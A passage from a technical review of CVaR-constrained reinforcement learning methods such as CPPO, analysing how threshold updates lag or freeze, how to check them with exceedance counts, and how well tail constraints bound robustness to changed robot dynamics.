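where $\pi_\eta$ is the policy learned for that threshold and $K$ is a large enough penalty weight. In the two-policy example, take $d = 20$ and $K = 1$. At $\eta = 5$ both policies have $G = 55$, so the erratic policy scores $110 - 35 = 75$ and is the better choice. At $\eta = 12$ the steady policy has $G = 12$, meets the limit and scores 100. Each update multiplies a threshold's weight by the exponential of its score times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the odds of 12 against 5 grow by a factor of $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ per update, and training leaves the trap.

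Kim and colleagues prove that this process converges to a global optimum if the sets of states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite. However, the agent has to learn good policies for many thresholds it will eventually discard. Each constraint also needs its own threshold, so the number of combinations grows quickly as constraints are added.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues that constrained the worst quarter of costs, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limits on all tasks. They think the optimality guarantee is the likely reason. That is plausible, but the tested version used neural networks and a continuous range of thresholds, which the theorem does not cover. It also had a network that predicts the distribution of future costs, which CPPO, one of the baselines, lacks.

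### Several threshold steps before each policy step

A simpler way to keep the threshold ahead of the policy is to update it more often. *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this in an algorithm called C-PPO, which is unrelated to CPPO. C-PPO decides which joint angles of a real robotic arm to transmit to a digital copy, so as to send as few data packets as possible while limiting the CVaR of the copy's error.

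Before each policy step, C-PPO takes 500 gradient steps on the threshold:

$$\eta^{(k+1)} = \eta^{(k)} - \ell_\eta\,\frac{\partial \hat G}{\partial \eta}\big(\eta^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 500, \quad \ell_\eta = 0.002.$$

If the CVaR is within the limit, the policy takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. This rule has no multiplier, so the threshold doesn't freeze.

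Even with 500 steps between policy steps, the threshold can fall only slowly. The slope of $\hat G$ is at most 1, so the threshold can fall by at most $500 \times 0.002 = 1$ in that interval, although at $\alpha = 0.95$ it can rise by up to 19. The experiment's limit was 25. If the quantile were also 25 and the threshold started at 40, the threshold would need at least 15 rounds to reach the quantile. During that time, the inflated CVaR could cause the agent to reduce cost when it should be increasing reward.

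The paper is ambiguous about the confidence level. Its formula divides by $1-\alpha$, but its list of settings gives the confidence level as $1-\alpha = 0.95$. If both are taken literally, the formula would average the worst 95% of values instead of the worst 5%.

C-PPO also measures a different tail because it applies the formula to a network's predictions of an action's average future cost, rather than to the costs of complete episodes. This provides plenty of data, since a batch of 256 predictions has about 13 in its worst 5%. But like bootstrapped returns, these predictions average out disasters that happen by chance.

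The threshold does not affect which episodes the policy learns from, either. It only helps determine whether the next step is for reward or cost, and cost steps lower the average cost. In the two-policy example, the erratic policy violates the limit, which correctly triggers cost steps. But both policies have an average cost of 10, so those steps do not favor the steady one.

On the robotic arm, the measured CVaR fluctuated around its limit, and 98.5% of long-term costs stayed below 25. Constraining the average instead of the CVaR raised the average modelling error from 0.032 to 0.041. Meng and colleagues tested four versions with components removed or replaced, but none varied the number of threshold steps, so the benefit of those steps is unknown.

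### Sorting the batch instead

With enough steps on a fixed batch, the threshold reaches a minimizer of $\hat G$, which is a quantile of the batch. Sorting the costs finds it immediately:

$$\eta = C_{(q)}, \qquad q = \lceil \alpha N \rceil,$$

where $C_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest cost. This rule needs no learning rate, starting value or multiplier, and it has no memory of earlier policies.

Sootla and colleagues use it in a baseline for Sauté RL, following a 2015 method by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor. They take an existing algorithm for expected-cost constraints and replace the average cost with the average over the tail of the sorted batch. In the notation used here, their estimator is

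$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}} = \frac{1}{N-q}\sum_{i=q}^{N} C_{(i)}.$$

The printed sum starts one episode too early and should start at $q+1$. For the ten costs at $\alpha = 0.8$, $q$ is 8 and the formula gives $(25+40+90)/2 = 77.5$ instead of 65. Code that counts list positions from zero would start at the right episode, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula.

The more serious difficulty is batch size. Sootla and colleagues ran the baseline with a 1% tail, to approximate a constraint that must hold in every episode. With fewer than 100 episodes, $\lceil 0.99N \rceil = N$ and the formula divides by zero. An implementation has to keep at least one episode in the tail, and its CVaR estimate is then the largest cost in the batch. The baseline failed on a simulated arm that had to avoid a forbidden region. It was somewhat competitive on two navigation tasks, but a significant number of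 episodes still exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues did not compare the baseline with a learned threshold.

Because a batch quantile starts afresh each time, it is noisier than a slowly moving threshold. For large batches its standard deviation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the true quantile. With normally distributed costs, $\alpha = 0.9$ and 50 episodes, this is 0.24 standard deviations of the cost, compared with 0.07 for the counting step above.

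Moving the threshold only part of the way to each new batch quantile reduces the noise, from 0.24 to 0.10 with a weight of 0.3 on the new value. But small batches also bias the quantile, and averaging does not remove that bias. In batches of ten from the erratic policy, the ninth smallest cost is 105 if at least two disasters occur, which happens about 8.6% of the time, and 5 otherwise. The batch quantile therefore averages 13.6, and a smoothed threshold fluctuates around that value, although the true VaR is 5. The counting step does not have this bias. For any threshold between 5 and 105, only 5% of episodes cost more, so the step lowers the threshold on average until it reaches 5.

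Mead and colleagues object that CVaR policy gradients use samples inefficiently because they discard most episodes. Changing the threshold rule does little about this, because the hinge is zero outside the tail whether the quantile is learned or computed by sorting.

### A quantile recursion of its own

The counting step can also run after every episode, without waiting for a batch:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \ell_q\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{C \le \eta\}\big),$$

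where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{C \le \eta\}$ is 1 if the episode costs at most $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. An episode above the threshold raises it by $\alpha\ell_q$, and one at or below lowers it by $(1-\alpha)\ell_q$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, one expensive episode balances four cheaper ones. The average movement is $\ell_q(\alpha - F(\eta))$, which is zero at the quantile. Apart from ties, this is CPPO's rule with the constant $1-\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$.

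Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023) use such a recursion in quantile-based PPO, updating the quantile on a faster timescale than the policy. They maximize a quantile of the return without a constraint or multiplier, so the freeze cannot occur. But this objective, like VaR, is insensitive to extreme losses. For a CVaR constraint, the useful part is the separate threshold recursion, combined with the usual hinge penalty.

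The recursion needs very little data, but its learning rate has to suit the scale of the costs. At high confidence levels, it also reacts slowly when the quantile falls. At $\alpha = 0.99$, each episode with a cost below the threshold lowers the threshold by only $0.01\ell_q$, while each episode with a cost above it raises it by $0.99\ell_q$.

The table shows how the rules move the threshold from a starting value of 60, using the ten-episode batch at $\alpha = 0.8$. All learning rates are 10. Any value from 25 to 40 is a correct quantile of the batch.

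| Rule | Threshold after the batch |
|---|---|
| Counting step with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 59 |
| Counting step with $\lambda = 0$ | 60 |
| Counting step without the factor $\lambda$ | 55 |
| Five such steps on the same batch | 40 |
| Recursion after every episode | 50 |
| Sorting | 25 |

Sorting follows the batch most closely, but this is an advantage only if the batch represents the policy well.

### What is known about the released code

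CPPO's behaviour depends on which of these rules an implementation uses. Ying and colleagues write that their code builds on SpinningUp, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs. FinRL, a project for financial reinforcement learning, has a version for stock trading. FinRL Contest's *Task 1 FinRL-DeepSeek for Stock Trading* lists the training script, `train_cppo.py`, and a second script that adds trading recommendations and risk scores from a language model.

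Neither the CPPO paper nor the contest documentation shows how the released code updates the threshold, whether it caps the penalty, or what default settings it uses. Readers can't infer these details from the published algorithm, because working code must differ from it to correct the misprinted signs.

The contest documentation recommends monitoring the average return, the change in the policy at each update, and the fraction of clipped updates. These might not reveal a frozen or badly lagging threshold. A more direct check is to log $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the fraction of new episodes that cost more than $\eta$. For smoothly varying costs, that fraction should stay near $1-\alpha$ while the constraint binds. If it stays at zero, the hinge isn't penalizing anything.

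## Does the threshold follow the true quantile?

If the policy stopped changing while $\lambda$ was positive, the threshold would settle near the value that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes exceed, because the counting step averages zero there. But the policy changes during training, and its quantile changes too. If the quantile moves faster than the threshold can, the threshold can stay far from it throughout training.

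Let $s = \ell_\eta\lambda$ be the effective step size, and suppose the quantile falls by $r$ per update while the spread of costs stays the same. The threshold then trails at the distance where its average step equals $r$:

$$s\,\frac{F(\eta)-\alpha}{1-\alpha} = r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(C>\eta) = (1-\alpha)\Big(1-\frac{r}{s}\Big).$$

The table shows what this means for normally distributed costs at $\alpha = 0.9$. A negative $r/s$ means that costs are rising.

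| $r/s$ | Episodes above the threshold | Threshold minus quantile (standard deviations) | Average hinge, relative to a perfect threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | −0.44 | 236% |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.36 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.04 | 7% |
| 1 or more | tends to 0% | keeps growing | tends to 0% |

The average penalty shrinks faster than the exceedance rate. When the quantile falls at half the threshold's maximum speed, half as many episodes as usual get a penalty, but the average penalty shrinks by more than half.

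### How far the threshold can travel

Adding up the limits on a single counting step shows how far the threshold can move in $n$ updates:

$$\text{fall} \le \ell_\eta\sum_{k=1}^n \lambda_k, \qquad \text{rise} \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\ell_\eta\sum_{k=1}^n \lambda_k.$$

A run of 3 million simulated steps in batches of 4,000 has 750 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold can fall by at most 7.5 units over the whole run and, at $\alpha = 0.9$, rise by at most 67.5.

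CPPO's threshold has to move downward, its slow direction, because the cost is the negated return and so falls as the robot learns. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, CPPO's final average returns were between about 3,100 and 3,700 on four of five simulated robots, so if an untrained robot earns close to nothing, the quantile has to fall by thousands. Discounting shrinks this distance, but not enough. A return of 3,000 over 1,000 steps is 3 per step, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ adds up to about 300, still 40 times what the threshold can cover. Dividing all costs by a large constant would let the threshold cover the distance, as would some of the other update rules.

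### A silent hinge and a growing multiplier

Once the threshold is above every cost and the hinge is silent, the policy step is plain PPO, and the other two updates reduce to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \ell_\lambda(\eta - d), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \ell_\eta\lambda.$$

These are the equations of a mass on a spring. With a fixed limit and $\lambda$ starting at zero, the gap $\eta - d$ closes after about $\pi/(2\sqrt{\ell_\eta\ell_\lambda})$ updates, regardless of its initial size. By then $\lambda$ has grown to the initial gap times $\sqrt{\ell_\lambda/\ell_\eta}$. With both learning rates at 0.01, a gap of 3,000 closes in about 157 updates, but $\lambda$ grows to about 3,000.

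A steadily improving policy is closer to what happens in training. Suppose costs fall by 4 per update, from 0 to −3,000 over 750 updates, and the limit falls with them. Suppose also that the threshold and $\lambda$ both start at 0, and that the spread of costs is small compared with these distances. With $\ell_\eta = 0.01$ and $\ell_\lambda = 0.0001$, the threshold falls by only about 270 over the whole run, and the hinge is zero almost from the start. Raising $\ell_\lambda$ to 0.01 lets the threshold catch up after about 314 updates, when $\lambda$ is near 800. By then the agent has trained for about 300 updates with no penalty. At $\alpha = 0.9$, each unit of cost above the threshold now lowers an episode's penalized return by about 8,000, which is enough to swamp the reward.

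Zeng and Dixit cap $\lambda$, which prevents the explosion but permanently limits how fast the threshold can move. With $\lambda_{\max} = 1$ and the same learning rate, 750 updates can lower the threshold by at most 7.5.

The Adam optimizer cancels out a constant $\lambda$, so 750 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 again move the threshold about 7.5 units, now in both directions. The threshold no longer rises quickly. A growing $\lambda$ also loses most of its benefit, because linear growth makes Adam's steps less than twice as long. To follow costs that fall by 4 per update, the threshold would need a learning rate of about 4, far above the usual values for Adam.

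### Twenty episodes and two exceedances

Raising the learning rate makes the threshold faster but also more sensitive to chance. A batch of 20 episodes at $\alpha = 0.9$ contains on average 2 episodes above the true quantile, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 1.34.$$

Even when the threshold equals the true quantile, 12% of such batches contain no exceedance and lower the threshold by $s$, the largest possible fall. Another 32% contain three or more and raise it. The random part of each step has a standard deviation of $0.67s$. A single batch is too small to distinguish a correct threshold from a lagging one, because a lag that halves the exceedance rate only changes the expected count from 2 to 1.

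For small errors, the lag is approximately $r(1-\alpha)/(s f(q))$, where $f(q)$ is the density of the cost at the quantile, and batch noise adds the variance $s\alpha/(2Nf(q))$ given earlier. Adding the squared lag to the variance and minimizing the sum gives

$$s^* = \left(\frac{4N r^2 (1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha f(q)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The threshold can track the true quantile well even with small batches. If costs are normally distributed, batches have 20 episodes, and the quantile falls by 0.01 standard deviations per update, the best step size is about 0.08 standard deviations. The typical error is then 0.12 standard deviations, which barely affects the measured CVaR.

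Keeping $s$ in the right range is difficult because it contains $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ drops to a tenth of its suitable value, $s$ is 0.008, which is below the speed of the quantile, so the threshold falls behind and stops tracking the costs. If $\lambda$ is ten times too large, the threshold fluctuates by roughly half a standard deviation. The second error is much less harmful, but the update to the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on violations of the limit, not on how well the threshold tracks the quantile.

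### What CPPO's returns suggest

It is hard to tell whether any of this happened in published runs. Ying and colleagues plot returns during training and under disturbances, and Zeng and Dixit compare training curves of average return, but neither paper plots the threshold against the quantile of episode returns.

The final returns offer an indirect clue. If the hinge was inactive for most of training, CPPO would amount to PPO with different random seeds, and the two should perform alike. Ying and colleagues trained 10 policies per method and report means and standard deviations, from which the last column is calculated.

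| Robot | PPO | CPPO | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 0.7 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 1.5 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 4.1 |

CPPO's average is higher on all five robots, but the gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds only on Swimmer. Swimmer also has by far the smallest returns, so a threshold that started near zero would have to move least to reach the true quantile there. A lagging threshold would produce this pattern, but so would an active hinge that happens to help Swimmer most. The much smaller spread on Hopper is some evidence that the penalty had an effect there too.

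### A direct test on walking speed

Lee and colleagues did compare a learned threshold with a quantile. Their constraint limits the CVaR of a robot's speed at single time steps. PPO first updates the policy with the threshold and multiplier held fixed, using the reward

$$r_t + \lambda\Big(c - \eta - \frac{(v_t - \eta)^+}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

where $v_t$ is the speed and $c$ the speed limit. The algorithm then collects new rollouts with the updated policy and takes one gradient step on $\eta$ and one on $\lambda$.

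The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for reinforcement learning with constraints. Its simulated robots are deterministic, so Lee and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action (actions range from −1 to 1). They set $\alpha = 0.7$, which constrains the fastest 30% of steps, and set the speed limits to half the top speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. They used 8 trajectories per threshold update and trained for 5 to 18 million steps across all their tasks.

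After training, they ran each robot for 100 more episodes without learning and plotted the distribution of its speed. The final threshold matched the upper 30% quantile of that distribution. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula predicts this result, although their stated aim was to check that the threshold converges to the CVaR.

Lee and colleagues tuned the step sizes and starting values to get this match. They tried step sizes from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ on Hopper and Walker2d and kept $5\times10^{-5}$ for both the threshold and the multiplier, because both then converged within 15 million steps. They also chose starting values from which the threshold could reach the speed limit during training. A policy that meets the limit can't have a quantile above it, so the last column is the farthest the threshold needed to rise.

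| Robot | Starting threshold | Speed limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.300 | 3.210 | 1.910 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.740 | 0.640 |
| Swimmer | 0.000 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Walker2d | 0.975 | 2.342 | 1.367 |

These distances are tiny compared with episode returns, which are in the thousands. The threshold also had to move in the easier direction. It has to rise because a robot speeds up as it learns to walk, and at $\alpha = 0.7$ the threshold can rise 2.3 times as fast as it can fall.

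The multiplier $\lambda$ started at zero, so the threshold could not move at first. For HalfCheetah, at a constant speed $v$ above 1.3, the formula gives a constraint value of $1.3 + (v-1.3)/0.3$, which exceeds the limit of 3.21 once $v$ passes about 1.87. The true CVaR at that speed is also about 1.87, well below the limit. The low threshold would therefore make the constraint appear violated when it was not, and this would first raise $\lambda$ and let the threshold move.

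### Steps are not episodes

This test uses a quantile of speeds at individual steps, but CPPO needs a quantile of episode totals. Suppose one robot moves at speed 1 for 70% of every episode and at speed 3 for the rest. Another moves at speed 1 for the whole episode in 70% of its episodes and at speed 3 in the others. Their step speeds have the same distribution, and the worst 30% of steps average 3 for both. Over 1,000 steps, however, the first robot always totals 1,600, while the second totals either 1,000 or 3,000. The worst 30% of episodes therefore average 1,600 for the first robot and 3,000 for the second.

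There are also far more steps than episodes. Eight complete episodes contain up to 8,000 speeds but only eight episode totals, of which 2.4 on average lie above the 70% quantile. Successive speeds are correlated, so they carry less information than 8,000 independent values would, but a walking robot repeats its gait many times per episode. A threshold that settles on step data could still be very noisy on episode data.

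The constraint also discounts later steps. If Lee and colleagues weighted the constraint by their listed discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of a long episode carry 63% of the weight. A plain histogram counts all steps equally, so an exact match requires speeds early in an episode to resemble those later.

The comparison took place after training, so it confirms that the threshold settled near the true quantile, but not that it followed the quantile during training. The training curves show $\eta$ and $\lambda$ oscillating around stable values by the end, but they don't show whether the threshold was near the quantile while the robot was still learning to walk.

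### Navigation with a limit of zero

The same paper reports results on four navigation tasks in which the cost is 1 at each step where the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The reported costs and rewards are averages over the last 10 evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
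| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constraint removed every violation in these episodes. It reduced the agent's reward by almost 90% on Button, but on Push the constrained agent did better than the unconstrained one. Ten clean episodes are encouraging but not conclusive, because a policy that has violations in 10% of episodes would still complete ten without any 35% of the time.

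These tasks provide almost no evidence about the threshold, though. The limit was zero and the cost is never negative, so the CVaR can meet the limit only if no step has a cost, which a limit of zero on expected cost would also require. The threshold started at 0, which is the correct quantile for an agent that obeys the rules, and at that value the hinge equals the cost.

### When the relaxation is exact

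Lee and colleagues also prove a partial duality result, which explains why the starting threshold can matter. For a fixed $\eta$, their problem is an ordinary constrained problem with a transformed reward at each step. An earlier theorem shows that such a problem has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian relaxation, provided some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. If this holds for every threshold in an interval $I$ around the optimal one, then

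$$\max_{\eta\in I}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi,\eta,\lambda)$$

equals the optimal value of the original problem. The result is partial because only the policy and the multiplier change places, while the threshold stays outside. For a policy network that can approximate any policy to within $\epsilon$, the loss is at most of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The steady and erratic policies illustrate the condition if each episode lasts one step, which makes step and episode costs equal. With $d = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the steady policy strictly satisfies the constraint for thresholds between 10 and 20, a range that includes its quantile of 12. At a threshold of 5, where the gradient method got stuck earlier, neither policy nor any mixture of the two is feasible, so the theorem does not apply.

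Nobody knows the interval $I$ in advance, so the algorithm searches the whole range of thresholds. A good initial guess makes it more likely to end up inside $I$. The paper's convergence theorem requires only one trajectory per update, but it guarantees an approximately stationary point, not the best threshold. It also assumes that PPO nearly solves the policy problem for each pair $(\eta,\lambda)$. Lee and colleagues acknowledge how much computation the method needs and do not settle whether full duality holds without the extra condition.

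### Noise that remains with a perfect threshold

Good tracking would not make a small tail easy to measure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, first posted in January 2026, analyses the CVaR estimate with the threshold fixed at the true quantile. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated constraint value, relative to its squared distance from the limit, is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat G)}{(\text{CVaR}-d)^2} = \left(\frac{\text{CVaR}-\text{VaR}}{\text{CVaR}-d}\right)^2\left(\frac{R}{(1-\alpha)N}-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

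where $R$ is the mean squared excess over the quantile in tail episodes, divided by the square of their mean excess.

For an exponential tail, $R = 2$. Suppose the CVaR exceeds the limit by as much as it exceeds the VaR. With 50 episodes, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is 62% of the violation at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 141% at $\alpha = 0.98$. At $\alpha = 0.98$, the multiplier will often move the wrong way even though the threshold equals the true quantile.

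Bounded costs can be an exception. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, the excess over the quantile shrinks along with the tail. At a fixed distance from the limit, the constraint value then becomes easier to estimate, but the policy gradient doesn't, because the earlier lower bound on its noise still holds.

The paper also measures the effect on the icy grid with 30 seeds. The relative variance of the CVaR estimates grew as the tail fraction shrank, while the relative variance of estimates from Canary, the paper's own method, stayed flat. Canary uses the mean and variance of all episode costs to bound the probability of a high cost (Cantelli's inequality), so most episodes contribute to its estimate when costs are common. The CVaR measurements came from CVaR-CPO, which has no threshold like CPPO's, so they are evidence about tail estimates in general.

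The CPPO runs in the same paper are harder to interpret. On the icy grid, between 32% and 37% of episodes exceeded the cost limit under all 12 multiplier settings tried, compared with a target of 2%. Even raising $\lambda$ to its cap made no difference, and the paper concludes that CPPO behaved like unconstrained PPO. A hinge term that stayed at zero would have this effect, but so might a shortage of tail episodes, because 50 episodes contain on average only one from a 2% tail. On the energy-budget task, stronger settings reduced violations to about twice the target, but training became unstable beyond that point. The paper gives no values of $\eta$, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

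### An exceedance check on new episodes

A simple test can separate them. Freeze the policy and the threshold, run $n$ new episodes, and count how many cost more than $\eta$. If the threshold is at the quantile and costs vary smoothly, the count should be close to

$$n(1-\alpha) \;\pm\; 2\sqrt{n\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the threshold matches the true quantile at $\alpha = 0.9$, about 50 ± 13 of 500 episodes (two standard deviations) should have costs above it. A threshold that lags enough to halve the exceedance rate would give about 25, and one above every cost would give none. At $\alpha = 0.98$ the expected count is 10 ± 6, so a smaller tail needs more episodes for the same relative precision.

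The episodes have to be new because reusing the batch that set the threshold would bias the test. Sorting 20 costs and taking the 18th always leaves two above it, which looks like exactly 10%. If costs are continuous, on average 3/21 (14.3%) of new episodes will exceed that value. The agent should also sample actions from its policy, as it does in training, since many evaluations use the policy's average action instead, which changes the distribution of costs.

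For costs with ties, such as collision counts, the right test is whether $1-\alpha$ lies between the fraction of episodes above $\eta$ and the fraction at or above it. This test makes sense only while the constraint binds.

The difference between $\eta$ and the empirical $\alpha$-quantile of the new episodes' costs also gives the tracking error in units of cost. With 500 normally distributed costs and $\alpha = 0.9$, the empirical quantile is accurate to about 0.08 standard deviations of the cost.

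A version of this check can run during training without extra episodes. Each new batch is a fair test of the threshold as it stood before the update, so the algorithm can count exceedances before updating the threshold. Twenty-five batches of 20 episodes give the same total of 500 episodes, although the policy changes somewhat over those batches. By the lag formula, an exceedance rate of 5% at $\alpha = 0.9$ means that the quantile is falling at about half the threshold's top speed.

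*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* separates real drift from counting noise by splitting the second half of training into 12 blocks and computing the share of episodes above the cost limit in each. It then takes the variance of these shares across blocks and subtracts the variance expected from chance alone. The same calculation works with $\eta$ in place of the limit. With 200 episodes per block and a constant 10% exceedance rate, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points from chance alone. If their standard deviation is 4 points, the true exceedance rate has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

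## Why a tail constraint is said to protect against changed dynamics

Even a threshold that perfectly tracks the quantile describes costs only in the training environment. A robot may later carry a heavier load or have noisier sensors, and its worst episodes may then have far higher costs. Ying and colleagues present CPPO largely as a defence against such changes. Their argument relies on the value function range, a property of a policy that the CVaR constraint does not control. An older argument, based on the dual form of CVaR, gives a guarantee, but only for a limited class of changes.

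### How changed transitions affect the return

The value $V(s)$ is the average discounted return that a policy earns from state $s$ onward. The value function range is the gap between the policy's best and worst states:

$$\Delta_V = \max_s V(s) - \min_s V(s).$$

Suppose the transition probabilities change from $P$ to $\hat P$, while the policy and the rewards stay the same. If $\hat J$ is the average return after the change, Theorem 1 in the CPPO paper bounds the difference:

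$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\Delta_V.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ over all states and actions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

The proof follows the policy through the changed environment. At each step it compares the average value of the next state under the new and the old probabilities. Adding up these differences gives the exact change in return:

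$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in the changed environment, with less weight on later steps. The probability differences sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from $V$ changes nothing. If that constant is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, what remains is at most $\Delta_V/2$ in size. The absolute differences add up to at most $2\tau$, so the bracket is at most $\tau\Delta_V$.

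This gives a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, as does the proof in the paper's appendix. The theorem as stated has an extra factor of 2, so its bound is correct but twice as loose as necessary.

Researchers call bounds of this type simulation lemmas, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves one as a standard step. The original lemma uses the largest possible return instead of the range $\Delta_V$. Using the range makes the bound noticeably tighter for a policy whose states all have similar values.

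Theorem 2 covers disturbed observations. An adversary shows the agent a false state $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$, and the agent acts on what it sees. The same proof, with action probabilities instead of transition probabilities, gives

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\omega\,\Delta_V + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\omega\,R_{\max},$$

where $\omega$ is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions in $s$ and in $\nu(s)$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute size, at one step. The second term is there because a different action can change the immediate reward as well as the next state. It does not contain the range. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals $200\,\omega R_{\max}$, so even a range of zero would leave a large possible loss.

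The distance $\omega$ also depends on how random the policy is. Suppose the policy draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution and the false observation shifts its mean by 1. Then $\omega$ is 0.38 if the standard deviation is 1, and almost exactly 1 if it is 0.1. Policies often become less random as they learn, which weakens this bound.

### From the range to a tail average

In slides about the paper, Ying and colleagues summarize the two theorems by writing that controlling the range controls both kinds of disturbance. However, CPPO doesn't constrain the range, because reducing the highest state value would conflict with maximizing return. They try to raise the lowest value instead. They consider focusing on the single worst state too pessimistic, and state values too hard to estimate precisely, so they replace the lowest value with the tail average of $V$ over starting states,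 and then replace that with the tail average of episode returns.

Theorem 3 connects the two tail averages. For a random starting state $s_0$ it gives, in cost form,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(-V(s_0)) \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

The inequality holds because episodes that begin in the worst $1-\alpha$ of starting states make up a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all episodes, so their average cost can't exceed that of the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes. The left side can be far below the right because $V$, like a bootstrapped return, averages later disasters together with other outcomes. For example, if the erratic policy always starts in the same state, the left side is 10 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and the right side is 55.

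A constraint $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ therefore does limit the tail average over starting states. But the range depends on the worst of all states, and

$$\max_s\big(-V(s)\big) \;\ge\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(-V(s_0)).$$

The constraint sets an upper limit on the right side of this inequality, but the left side can still be arbitrarily large. The constraint also does not limit the highest state value, so it does not bound the range from either end.

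Ying and colleagues justify the first replacement by noting that CVaR approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Here that would be the maximum over starting states, and simulated robots start in nearly the same state every time. One example is Hopper, a one-legged robot that Ying and colleagues also use. According to the documentation for Farama's simulation library Gymnasium, Hopper starts upright at a height of 1.25, with random noise of at most 0.005 added to each position and velocity. By default, the robot in Farama's version counts as healthy until it tilts by 0.2 radians, forty times the largest starting tilt. The states from which Hopper is about to fall are therefore far outside the set that the tail average covers.

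Starting some training episodes mid-stumble would bring the tail average closer to what Theorem 1 requires, because the constraint would then at least measure the values of dangerous states.

### Two policies the constraint cannot tell apart

A small example, adapted from a two-state process in Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows how large the gap can be. A robot on a path earns 1 per step, and a robot in a pit earns 0. Every episode starts on the path. In training the robot never slips, so it never sees the pit. One policy would climb out of the pit in a single step, and the other would stay there forever. After training, the path becomes slippery, and the robot falls into the pit with probability 1% per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$:

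| | Climbs out | Stays in the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Return of every training episode | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR of the training cost, at any $\alpha$ | −100 | −100 |
| Value of the pit in training | 99 | 0 |
| Value function range | 1 | 100 |
| Average return on the slippery path | 99.0 | 50.3 |
| Actual loss | 0.98 | 49.7 |
| Bound from the proof of Theorem 1 | 0.99 | 99 |

Both policies satisfy the strictest limit any policy could meet, $d = -100$. The range distinguishes them very well, and the bound is almost exact for the policy that climbs out. So Theorem 1 is informative when the range is small, but CPPO cannot make it small here because the two policies produce identical training episodes, and therefore the same hinge penalty, threshold and multiplier.

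The range is also small when a policy does equally badly in every state. Ying and colleagues explain that two weak baselines lost little return under disturbance because all their state values were low. A small range is therefore desirable only in a policy that also earns a good return.

### A heavier robot in a deterministic simulator

Ying and colleagues test robustness to changed transitions by altering the robot's mass. Theorem 1 guarantees almost nothing for that kind of change. In a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. A heavier robot ends up in a slightly different state, so the old and new distributions have no outcome in common. As *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) notes, the total variation distance between two single points is 1 unless they coincide.

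With $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the printed bound is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.99}{0.01}\,\Delta_V = 198\,\Delta_V,$$

or $99\,\Delta_V$ with the constant from the proof. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and no change of dynamics can cost more than 100. The printed bound improves on this only if the range is below about 0.5, which is half of one step's maximum reward.

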